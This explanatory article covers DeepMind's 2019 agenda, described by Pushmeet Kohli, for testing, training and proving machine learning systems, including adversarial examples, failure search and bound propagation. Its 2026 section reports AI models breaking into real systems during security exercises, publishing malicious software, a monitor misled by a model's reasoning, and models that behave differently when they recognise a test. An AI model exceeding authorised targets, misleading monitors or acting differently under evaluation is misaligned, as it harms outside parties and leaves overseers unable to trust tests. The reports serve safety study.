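# Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's specification, robustness and verification agenda (80,000 Hours, 2019)

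## What Kohli said in 2019 and what the terms mean

Pushmeet Kohli is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. In 2019, when the lab was still called DeepMind, he led its research on making machine learning systems robust and on mathematically proving facts about their behaviour. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a computer learns to do a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such systems can do very well on average and still fail badly on particular inputs. Kohli proposed treating those failures much as software engineers treat bugs, by stating what the system should do, then testing whether it does, training it to do so, and proving that it does.

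The podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to tackle pressing world problems, published a long interview with Kohli on 3 June 2019. Robert Wiblin, the organisation's director of research, interviewed him, and Keiran Harris produced the episode. The episode page, Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, has the full transcript. Kohli gives almost no figures in the interview. His team had described the technical programme in a post on 28 March, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, which Wiblin had read under the title "Towards Robust and Verified AI".

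### Kohli's career and the two programmes

Kohli came to the subject from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to check whether a program does what its designers intended. A teacher of automata theory, the study of abstract machines, interested him in the field when he was an undergraduate in India. His department then nominated him, without his knowledge, for an internship at Microsoft Research in Redmond, where he joined a formal methods group. For his PhD he moved into computer vision and worked on optimisation methods for the image models of the time. He then spent nearly 11 years at Microsoft, according to TIME's 2023 profile *Pushmeet Kohli*, and joined DeepMind in 2017. At Microsoft he worked on computer graphics, game theory and the system that let the Kinect games sensor track a player's body. He told Wiblin that he first thought deeply about large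 learned models while working on Kinect.

The agenda's ideal of proof comes from formal methods, and its distrust of data seems to come from applied work. Kohli said that people who have built real applications already know that "the data sets are always biased" and have seen the hacks their colleagues use to get around the bias.

At the time of the interview, Kohli ran two programmes. One was the robustness team, called "safe and robust AI" in the interview and "Robust and Verified Deep Learning" in the March post, which lists seven members. The other applied AI to scientific problems too hard for a doctoral student with off-the-shelf tools. His example was predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. That project, AlphaFold, dominated a blind test of such predictions in 2020, and two of its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.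 DeepMind has since dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team, as Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* in August 2026.

TIME reported that Kohli was still leading both programmes in 2023. His current Google staff profile, *Pushmeet Kohli*, lists him as Chief Scientist of Google Cloud and Vice President at Google DeepMind, where he leads a unit for science and "strategic initiatives" whose work includes software and cybersecurity.

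### Machine learning as translation

When Wiblin asked whether advances in capability also tend to improve safety, Kohli answered by defining machine learning as a "translation service". A person gives it a specification, which is a statement of what a system should do, against which someone can check the system's behaviour. Machine learning then produces a system "which claims to have those properties", and Kohli's team existed to find out whether it really has them.

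Programmers once specified a program by writing down, step by step, how it should do its work. In supervised learning, they specify only what they want, by listing example inputs with the output each should produce. A learning algorithm then adjusts a neural network, a large mathematical function built in layers, until its outputs match the list. Kohli called the list a partial specification because no list of examples covers everything its makers have in mind.

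The training examples in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, specify the right answer for only a tiny fraction of the legible digits a model could be shown. There are 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If every pixel can take 256 shades of grey, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Most of them are static, but the legible digits among them still vastly outnumber the training images.

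In symbols, fitting the training set requires only that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for each example i, where f is the network, xᵢ an image and yᵢ its correct label. A lookup table that stored the 60,000 answers and returned "seven" for everything else would meet this requirement. Checking a system against its training examples is therefore easy and gives its makers very little information. They care about generalisation, which means behaving as intended on inputs outside the training set.

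How a network behaves between and beyond its training examples depends on inductive biases, a learning method's built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others. Some come from the network's architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so it tends to recognise an object wherever the object appears. Others come from the optimisation procedure, or from penalties that steer it away from complicated solutions. Kohli acknowledged that researchers had studied all this since the field began, but in his view models had become far more complicated and had begun to act in the real world, where a failure to generalise in one direction may do much more harm than a failure in another.

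The usual safeguard is to hold back some examples during training and test the system on those. This detects the lookup table. But Kohli and colleagues pointed out that it measures average performance on inputs that resemble the training data. A system can have a high average and still perform terribly in the worst case.

### The school bus and the ostrich

Kohli used a job interview to explain the worst case to Wiblin. An interviewer can judge a candidate from a few questions because both are human, so the interviewer can infer the rest. That inference would be harder with a bird and fails completely with a neural network. A network may label photographs very accurately, yet after a slight change to one of them it "will basically tell you that a school bus is an ostrich".

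The ostrich example comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network f labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still in its legal range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that people could barely see. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. In the AlexNet examples printed in the paper, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich".

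Random noise harms a classifier far less than changes chosen to fool it. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues cut accuracy to zero with chosen changes whose typical size was about 0.06. Random noise some sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. The failures were also not unique to one network. Images altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20.3 per cent of the time, while random noise of greater size never fooled the smaller network.

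Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. Suppose a unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. Changing every pixel by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the sum by ε times the total size of all the weights. No single pixel changes visibly, but over hundreds or thousands of pixels the small effects add up, whereas those of random changes mostly cancel out.

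An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In the March 2019 post, a classifier labels an altered image of a sloth as a race car with more than 99 per cent confidence, though no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.0078, about two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. This limit on the change to each pixel is the perturbation radius, written ε.

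In these cases, the training examples were only a partial specification. Everyone assumed that a change too small to see should not alter the label, but the examples did not include that rule. Written as a specification, the rule is that every image within ε of x must get the same label as x.

### Two ways of dividing the work

DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog in September 2018 with a post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues. In *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, on the forum LessWrong, Vika (2018) described that post as dividing AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Wiblin and Harris link to the post on the episode's page, but this three-part division doesn't come up in the conversation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses the same headings. The definitions below follow CSET's *Key Concepts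 in AI Safety*, with a household smoke alarm as the example for each.

The specification problem is how to make a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) borrows Ortega and Maini's distinction between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implemented. For example, the maker of a smoke alarm intends it to warn of fires, but builds a device that sounds when particles in the air pass a certain density, so burnt toast can set it off when there is no fire.

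Robustness means that the system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, including when it is given adversarial examples. A robust alarm still works in a freezing garage. Assurance means that people can analyse and understand the system. In the broader sense, it also means that they can monitor and correct the system, so that they have grounds to trust it. The alarm's test button, battery light and silencing switch serve these purposes.

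Six months later, Kohli and colleagues instead divided up the work to be done. They defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. A specification could include resistance to small perturbations, limits that rule out catastrophic failures, or agreement with the laws of physics. They set the field three tasks, which Kohli also listed in the interview when he described his team's purpose.

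| Task (March 2019) | With the smoke alarm | Place in the 2018 division |
|---|---|---|
| Testing: search for inputs on which the system breaks its specification | The maker hunts for kinds of fire that the alarm misses | Measures robustness and gives some assurance |
| Training: build a system that meets the specification as well as fitting the examples | The maker adjusts the sensor until it catches those fires too | Increases robustness |
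| Proving: show mathematically that the system meets the specification for every input in a stated set | An engineer derives from the circuit design that any smoke above the threshold sets off the horn | Gives assurance, usually about robustness |

The fit is loose, especially for specification, because each task begins with a specification that somebody has already written. If the maker chose the wrong threshold, the alarm can pass every test and be proven to meet its specification, yet still go off at breakfast. Kohli's team listed "learning specifications" among the directions for future work, suggesting that a system might start from a partial human specification and learn the rest from feedback. Much of assurance also falls outside the tasks, since a proof completed before release does not give an operator a way to intervene afterwards.

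Researchers still organise the field in much this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* groups the work on trustworthy systems into specifying and validating the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. It gives specification its own heading and puts robustness testing under verification.

### Statistical arguments and proofs

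Kohli told Wiblin that his team wanted to show that systems behave consistently "not just based on some statistical argument, but a formal mathematical argument". A statistical argument generalises from a sample. If a tester tries 1,000 random inputs and sees no failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 inputs of that kind. That is good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but a system that makes a million safety-critical decisions a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day.

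The estimate also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. Random sampling seldom finds adversarial examples, which lie in what Szegedy and colleagues called low-probability "pockets", so an attacker who searches for them can cause frequent failures in a system that rarely failed in the tester's sample. A tester can also search for them, and a single failure shows that the system breaks its specification. If the search finds none, the system may be sound or the search may have been weak.

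A proof covers every input in a set. In the image case, it establishes that f(x′) equals the correct label for every x′ whose pixels each lie within ε of those of x, no matter how likely the image is or who picked it. The guarantee applies only to that set and to the specification that was proved. A proof for changes of up to 0.0078 per pixel does not establish what happens at 0.01, or how the classifier labels a school bus photographed in fog.

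## Evidence from testing: searching for a system's failures

### The cost of random trials

The rarer a failure is, the longer a tester must wait to see it. To show that a system fails less often than some small rate ε (here a failure rate, not the perturbation radius), a tester needs at least about 1/ε random trials. Even 1/ε trials without a failure are weak evidence, because a system that fails at exactly the rate ε has a (1 − ε)^(1/ε), or about 37 per cent, chance of passing them all. The chance falls to 5 per cent only after about 3/ε trials.

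*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper co-written by Kohli, applies this to self-driving cars. If a manufacturer decides that one crash by its car would outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, it should keep the car off the road unless it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. Checking this by random testing takes at least 100 million miles with a test driver, and about 300 million for 95 per cent confidence.

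In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli compared his team's alternative to adaptive exams such as the GRE, in which each answer shapes the next question. An examiner who adapts the questions finds a candidate's weak spots faster than one with a fixed list. Wiblin took this to mean keeping the worst answer and asking harder questions of the same kind. Kohli agreed that this was right "at a simple level", but added that a correct answer can help too. If a car drives properly from A to B, the tester still gets clues from the drive about how the car chooses its actions, which help in picking the next route to try.

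### Predicting where an agent will fail

Uesato and colleagues tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system that acts step by step in an environment learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. Each run, or episode, begins from a starting situation x. Chance also affects the outcome, so the agent may fail from the same start on one run and not on the next. The researchers therefore trained a neural network, called the failure probability predictor, to estimate f(x), the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x. Using the predictor takes very little computation compared with running the agent, so a tester can screen thousands of starts and run the agent only from those with a high predicted probability of failure.

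They tried it on two simulated tasks. In the driving task, x was the shape of a race track, and the car failed if it hit a wall. In the humanoid task, x was the starting pose of a jointed human figure that had to stay standing, and the figure failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres.

Training the predictor is difficult because good agents provide few failures to learn from. After just under 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Running it for another 300,000 episodes would produce about three falls. So the researchers used records from earlier in training, when weaker versions of the agent fell much more often. They marked each record with the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so that the predictor could learn which starting conditions were difficult as well as which versions were weak.

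A simplified formula shows why this can work. Suppose f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ), where x is the start, θ is the version of the agent, g(x) is the difficulty of the start and h(θ) is how prone that version is to fail. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the finished one, its records contain 100 times as many failures to learn g from. The estimate of h for the finished agent may be badly wrong, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same number, so the search still ranks the starts in the same order.

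Uesato and colleagues drew n starts at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and drew a new batch if the agent didn't fail. They set n to 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. With a perfect predictor, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the single riskiest start. But a learned predictor makes mistakes, so that method could keep rerunning the agent from a start whose risk was overestimated.

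| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These are medians over five agents of the expected number of episodes. Each column has its own median, so the speed-ups are not exact ratios of the other two columns. The gain in computing time was smaller because training the predictor also takes time. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours by random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes of training, so the whole procedure was about 61 times faster.

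The humanoid case also shows how easily an ordinary test could mislead. At one fall per 110,000 episodes, the chance of seeing a fall in N random episodes is 1 − (1 − 1/110,000)^N. This reaches 95 per cent at about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training used. A tester who stopped at 11,000 episodes would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no falls.

The researchers also tried the simpler method of rerunning the starts that had caused failures during training. For the median humanoid agent, this found a failure in about 10,000 episodes, far fewer than random testing needed. But it found no failures for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle the recorded starts without losing the underlying weakness and still fell from other starts.

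### From one failure to a failure rate

A tester who deliberately picks the riskiest starting conditions will see far more failures than a user would. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to failures from conditions that are more common in testing than in normal use. Suppose 1 per cent of starting conditions in normal use are hazardous, and the agent fails in a tenth of those and never elsewhere, so its true failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A tester who starts half of 1,000 runs in hazardous conditions will see about 50 failures. Those conditions are 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, so each failure counts as one fiftieth. The weighted total is about 1 failure in 1,000 runs, which matches the true rate.

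In general, the estimate over T runs is

p̂ = (1/T) × Σ [P(xₜ)/Q(xₜ)] × cₜ

where P(x) is how often a start occurs in normal use, Q(x) is how often the tester picks it, and cₜ is 1 if run t fails and 0 if it doesn't. On average this equals the true rate for any Q that gives some chance to every start from which the agent can fail. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. Uesato and colleagues proved that the least noisy choice picks starts in proportion to P(x) × √f(x), and they put the predictor in place of the unknown f.

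They then counted how many runs it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability. The driving task took 750 runs instead of 11,000, and the humanoid task took 15,000 instead of 510,000. These gains, of 14 and 34 times, are much smaller than the gains in finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover every kind of failure.

The method is most fragile when the predictor underrates some kind of start from which the agent often fails, because the tester will then rarely try it. The estimate is still right on average over many repeated tests, but the estimate from a single test of limited length will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggested running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

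Better estimates can change which system a developer releases. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability rose and fell during training.

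This approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged this, and said the approach is insufficient where the failures look nothing alike. The assumption held well enough in two simulations. It is less safe when an agent gains new abilities late in training. For example, a simulated figure that cannot yet walk produces no records of tripping on stairs.

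Ruderman, Everett and colleagues provide some support for it in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*. They studied agents that matched people's average performance at finding a goal in three-dimensional mazes. They searched directly for maze layouts on which the agents did badly, rather than training a predictor. The agents failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes, and other agents, including some with very different architectures, failed on them too. According to Kohli and colleagues, random sampling almost never produced such mazes, and the failures persisted after the researchers removed many of the walls. A human tester would probably have looked for trouble in complicated mazes and might have missed these.

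### Weak attacks and false security

In February 2018, Kohli's team had shown how a weak search can make image classifiers look robust. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-examined several published defences against adversarial examples. They started from a network's adversarial risk, which is its average error when every image undergoes the worst change within the allowed limit. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers report the error that some particular attack manages to cause. Uesato and colleagues called the difference "obscurity":

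obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured with a given attack

No attack can do more damage than the worst case, so obscurity, the worst-case damage minus the damage the attack does, is never negative. A robustness score from testing is therefore either correct or too high.

Some defences were much less robust than their test results suggested. One passed each image through a filter trained to remove adversarial changes, and it had won a competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. In the replication by Uesato and colleagues, the defended classifier got 75 per cent of images right when the attack targeted the classifier without its filter. When they attacked the classifier and filter together, it got none right. Accuracy also fell from 36 per cent to about 1 per cent for a defence that randomly resized and padded images, and from 75 per cent to about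 10 per cent for one that slightly altered images to look more like the training data.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images, was the exception. Its accuracy was 47 per cent under the usual attack, and only 0.2 per cent of images withstood that attack but not a different kind. The researchers considered this a good sign but "far from conclusive". The pattern extended well beyond the defences they picked. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose such defences.

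Testing can show that a failure exists and estimate how often failures occur under stated conditions, but it cannot show that there are none. Kohli and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial testing often makes a model look more consistent with its specification than it is. Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people want, made a similar point in a later 80,000 Hours interview, part of which appears in Bensinger (2019), *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. Christiano was enthusiastic about adversarial testing, but called it a fundamental limitation that "your adversary isn't going to think of everything". He sees mathematical proof as partly a response to that limitation.

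### Automated testing of language models and agents

In 2019, Kohli's team hoped that AI could eventually help test AI. By 2026 the leading companies routinely used it this way, mostly on language models, which produce text and can also act as agents by running programs and using websites. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, covers long conversations designed to wear down the model's adherence to its rules, simulated users, planted opportunities to cheat, and alignment tests by two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI also simulated ordinary use. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, the simulation covered more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks and produced about half as many serious warnings as it had for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the 2018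 methods, the adversarial tests look for bad failures and the simulation estimates how often they happen.

The mathematics is harder to apply to a model that people use for almost anything. Importance sampling needs P(x), the frequency of each starting situation in normal use, and nobody can write that down for such a model. Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder. A simulator can measure the height of a head, but recognising a reckless or dishonest action takes judgement, and companies often use another model to judge.

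Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how this can go wrong in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It ran one of its monitors over the record of a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the actions had no real consequences. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

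### When a test is neither contained nor representative

That test was one of seven runs, across four incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

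A tester who provokes failures on purpose relies on the test environment to keep them harmless, as when a simulated car repeatedly hits a simulated wall. That assumption failed here, but a faulty setup does not explain every case. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a separate test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

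The incidents also exposed a gap in Anthropic's testing before release, which had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, which will catch that case. But the humanoid that handled every case where it had previously failed, and still fell in others, is a reason for caution about tests built from past incidents. Anthropic says other gaps probably remain, and it considers building tests that represent how a system behaves in use an open research problem.

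Testing is difficult partly because a model may react to being tested. When Anthropic re-created the exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if they believed the target was real.

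A model that recognises a test can also look safer than it is. Drawing on an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits or may have recognised the test. According to the news site Forkast, when Astra reasoned at length, Apollo Research found signs in 41.1 per cent of samples that the model was aware of being evaluated. OpenAI lists such awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests.

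The humanoid agent could not distinguish a test episode from any other, so its failure rate in testing applied to any set of episodes with the same mix of starting poses. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests, but don't show how it behaves elsewhere.

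## Evidence from proof: bounding everything a network can do

### Asking infinitely many questions at once

Even a strong search can miss a failure. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They tried to make it misclassify an image of an eight by adjusting the pixels 200 times from each of 10 random starting points, changing no pixel by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network still classified the image as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

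Kohli's team wanted guarantees that do not depend on the skill of the searcher. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he described this as asking a network an "infinite number of questions at the same time". He said that all the computation in the universe would not be enough to check even a digit classifier by trying its inputs one by one. But an infinite set can have simple bounds, just as four walls, a floor and a ceiling enclose the infinitely many points in a room. Similarly, a lowest and a highest value for each pixel define a box containing every image within ε of a given photograph. A program can then work out where the network sends the whole box.

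Software engineers call this abstract interpretation. They replace the exact values a program might hold with a simple description that covers all of them, and calculate with the description. For example, if x lies between 2 and 5, they can conclude that 3x + 1 lies between 7 and 16 without testing individual values. Kohli thought neural networks were in one respect easier to analyse this way than ordinary programs, because they repeat a few simple operations while ordinary programs mix many kinds.

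The specification takes the form of an inequality on the network's outputs z:

c·z + d ≤ 0 for every input whose values all lie within ε of the original's

The numbers c and d encode the property. An image classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest. Robustness means that each wrong label's score minus the right label's score is at most 0. To prove this, a verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) calculates an upper limit on the left-hand side. If that limit is 0 or less, the property holds for the whole box.

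### Interval bound propagation, step by step

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get such a limit. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, one layer at a time. The starting box has the original input as its centre μ and a radius r equal to ε in every direction. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b, which turns the box into one with

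new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The signs drop out because, in the worst case, each input moves in whichever direction pushes the result furthest. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU never goes down when its input goes up, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval.

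One example is a network with inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The specification is that the first unit's output minus the second's must stay at or below 0.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ (centre 0.2) | 0 to 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₁ + x₂ (centre 1.0) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| First unit, after ReLU | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Second unit, after ReLU | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
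| Upper limit on first minus second | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 |
| True maximum | −0.6 | −0.3 |

At ε = 0.1 the upper limit is below 0, which proves the property. At ε = 0.25 the property is still true, but the limit of +0.2 is too high to prove it. This happens because the calculation treats the two units separately, although both depend on x₁. The first unit reaches 0.7 only when x₁ is 0.85, and the second falls to 0.5 only when x₁ is 0.35, so both cannot happen at once. The method is therefore sound, meaning its proofs are always right, but incomplete, meaning it cannot prove every true property.

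### Tighter limits

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, recovered some of the lost information by putting a price on inconsistency. In the example, let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers that enter the two ReLUs. The method lets z₁, z₂ and the inputs each vary freely within their own intervals, and finds the maximum of

ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + λ₁[z₁ − (x₁ − x₂)] + λ₂[z₂ − (x₁ + x₂)]

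In any real run of the network, both square brackets equal zero, so this maximum is at least as high as the true one for any values of λ₁ and λ₂. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0, it equals the interval limit of +0.2. With λ₁ = −0.7 and λ₂ = 1, it drops to −0.15, which proves the property at ε = 0.25.

A computer searches for the multipliers that give the lowest limit. The search can stop at any point, because every choice of multipliers gives a valid limit. In the example, stopping early at λ₁ = −0.5 and λ₂ = 1 would still give a limit of −0.05. Unlike most earlier verifiers, the method also works for networks whose units follow smooth curves instead of ReLUs.

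The best limit of −0.15 is still above the true maximum of −0.3, because the first ReLU may be either on or off within the box. Treating the two cases separately gives the true maximum. If the unit is on, the difference equals −2x₂, which is at most −0.3. If it is off, the difference is at most −0.5. A complete verifier, which can in principle settle every question, keeps splitting cases like this until nothing is undecided. But 20 undecided units can produce more than a million cases, and Dvijotham and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

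Kohli did not regard that as fatal. He pointed out to Wiblin that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but that engineers have good tools that answer the question for many of the programs people actually write.

### Training networks that are easier to prove things about

Gowal and colleagues kept the crude interval method and changed the network instead. During training they computed the network's ordinary scores z for each image, and also a set of worst-case scores ẑ, which combine the lower limit for the right label with the upper limit for every other label. They then minimised

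L = κ × ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) × ℓ(ẑ, y)

where y is the right label and ℓ is a standard penalty for giving it too low a score relative to the others. The first term rewards fitting the examples and the second rewards meeting the specification. The weight κ started at 1 and fell gradually to ½.

They also started ε at zero and raised it slowly, and their experiments showed that this was necessary. At ε = 0 the worst-case scores equal the ordinary ones, so the network begins with ordinary training. If the network has not adapted to the intervals, they can widen at every layer at full ε, and the worst-case scores are probably too extreme to guide learning.

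They measured success by the verified error rate, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that the verifier cannot prove safe. On MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, they cut the best published rate from 19.32 to 8.05 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the rate at ε = 8/255 fell from 78.22 to 67.96 per cent. They also trained the first network with a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its verified error rate at ε = 1/255 was 93.87 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing.

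Intervals give looser limits than researchers had expected to need, but training adapted the networks to the method. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the interval calculation alone gave an error bound of 8.21 per cent, almost the same as the 8.05 per cent from a far slower solver. With a small network, one training pass through the digits took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for the leading rival method.

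Training the networks to be provable made them less accurate on unaltered images. The provable ImageNet network got 84.04 per cent of these images wrong, compared with 48.84 per cent for the same design trained normally.

### Proving something other than robustness

Robustness to small changes is convenient to prove, but users seldom care about that alone. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) observe that a self-driving car's vision system might be allowed to mistake a dog for a cat but not a tree for another car. They extended the mathematics to cover properties of this kind. One such property limits how much a classifier's answer can differ in meaning from the correct label. Another limits the error in the sum of two handwritten digits, as an accounting program might require.

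Their third property came from physics. They trained networks to predict the motion of a pendulum slowed by friction, which can only lose energy:

energy after the step ≤ energy before the step

The pendulum's state has only three numbers, so the researchers could compare their proofs with a brute-force check over 239,000 points. For small changes to the state, brute force confirmed the property for 73.98 per cent of test states, and the new method proved it for about 70 per cent. When the changes could be three times as large, the gap grew to about 22 percentage points.

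The proofs also revealed a difference between two pendulum models that had scored similarly on an ordinary test. The researchers proved the energy property for 64.16 per cent of test states with the first model and 34.53 per cent with the second. Over 200 steps, the first model followed the true swing closely and came to rest, while the second kept oscillating. The first model had an advantage because its training penalised violations of the energy property.

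As with the smoke alarm set to the wrong threshold, a system can be useless even when the proof about it is valid. For example, a model would satisfy the energy rule if it predicted that the pendulum would instantly drop to its lowest point and stop.

Choosing the set of inputs raises a similar difficulty. Ideally a proof would cover every reasonable input, but Qin and colleagues found that set hard to define in most applications, even for handwritten digits. They instead used small boxes around the test images, assuming that anything close to a valid image is also reasonable.

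### Where verification stands in 2026

Seven years after the interview, provably robust networks have improved, but mostly for very small changes to the input. The 2026 ImageNet result below comes from De Palma (2026), *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and the other two 2026 figures come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2018 column shows results for networks that Gowal and colleagues trained.

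| Images and perturbation radius | Verified error rate, 2018 | Verified error rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.98% | 33.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 67.96% | 64.51% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 93.87% | 85.88% |

Eight years of work on this type of network improved results at 8/255 by about three and a half percentage points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit there, and notes that designs that limit how fast the output can change do better.

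De Palma's results also show how far proof lags behind testing. An adversarially trained network classified 78.16 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 41.62 per cent correctly under a standard set of attacks at radius 8/255. A modern verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, could not prove any of the first 500 images safe at that radius. De Palma then trained a second network to imitate the first one's internal features while keeping its interval limits tight. The verifier proved 35.8 per cent of the same 500 images safe, but gaining those proofs meant giving up 23 points of ordinary accuracy, which fell to 55.13 per cent.

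The annual verification competition gives the best view of what the tools attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, and eleven did in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds, similar to those from interval propagation, with case-splitting on graphics processors. Computing time remains an obstacle. When Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six networks trained to be verifiable, with 1,000 seconds for each question, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, including 14 per cent of those about one wide network.

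The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some problems for this network allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The image transformers, which share their basic design with language models, are much smaller. The α,β-CROWN team proposed one benchmark of transformers with two or three layers each, and deliberately kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify.

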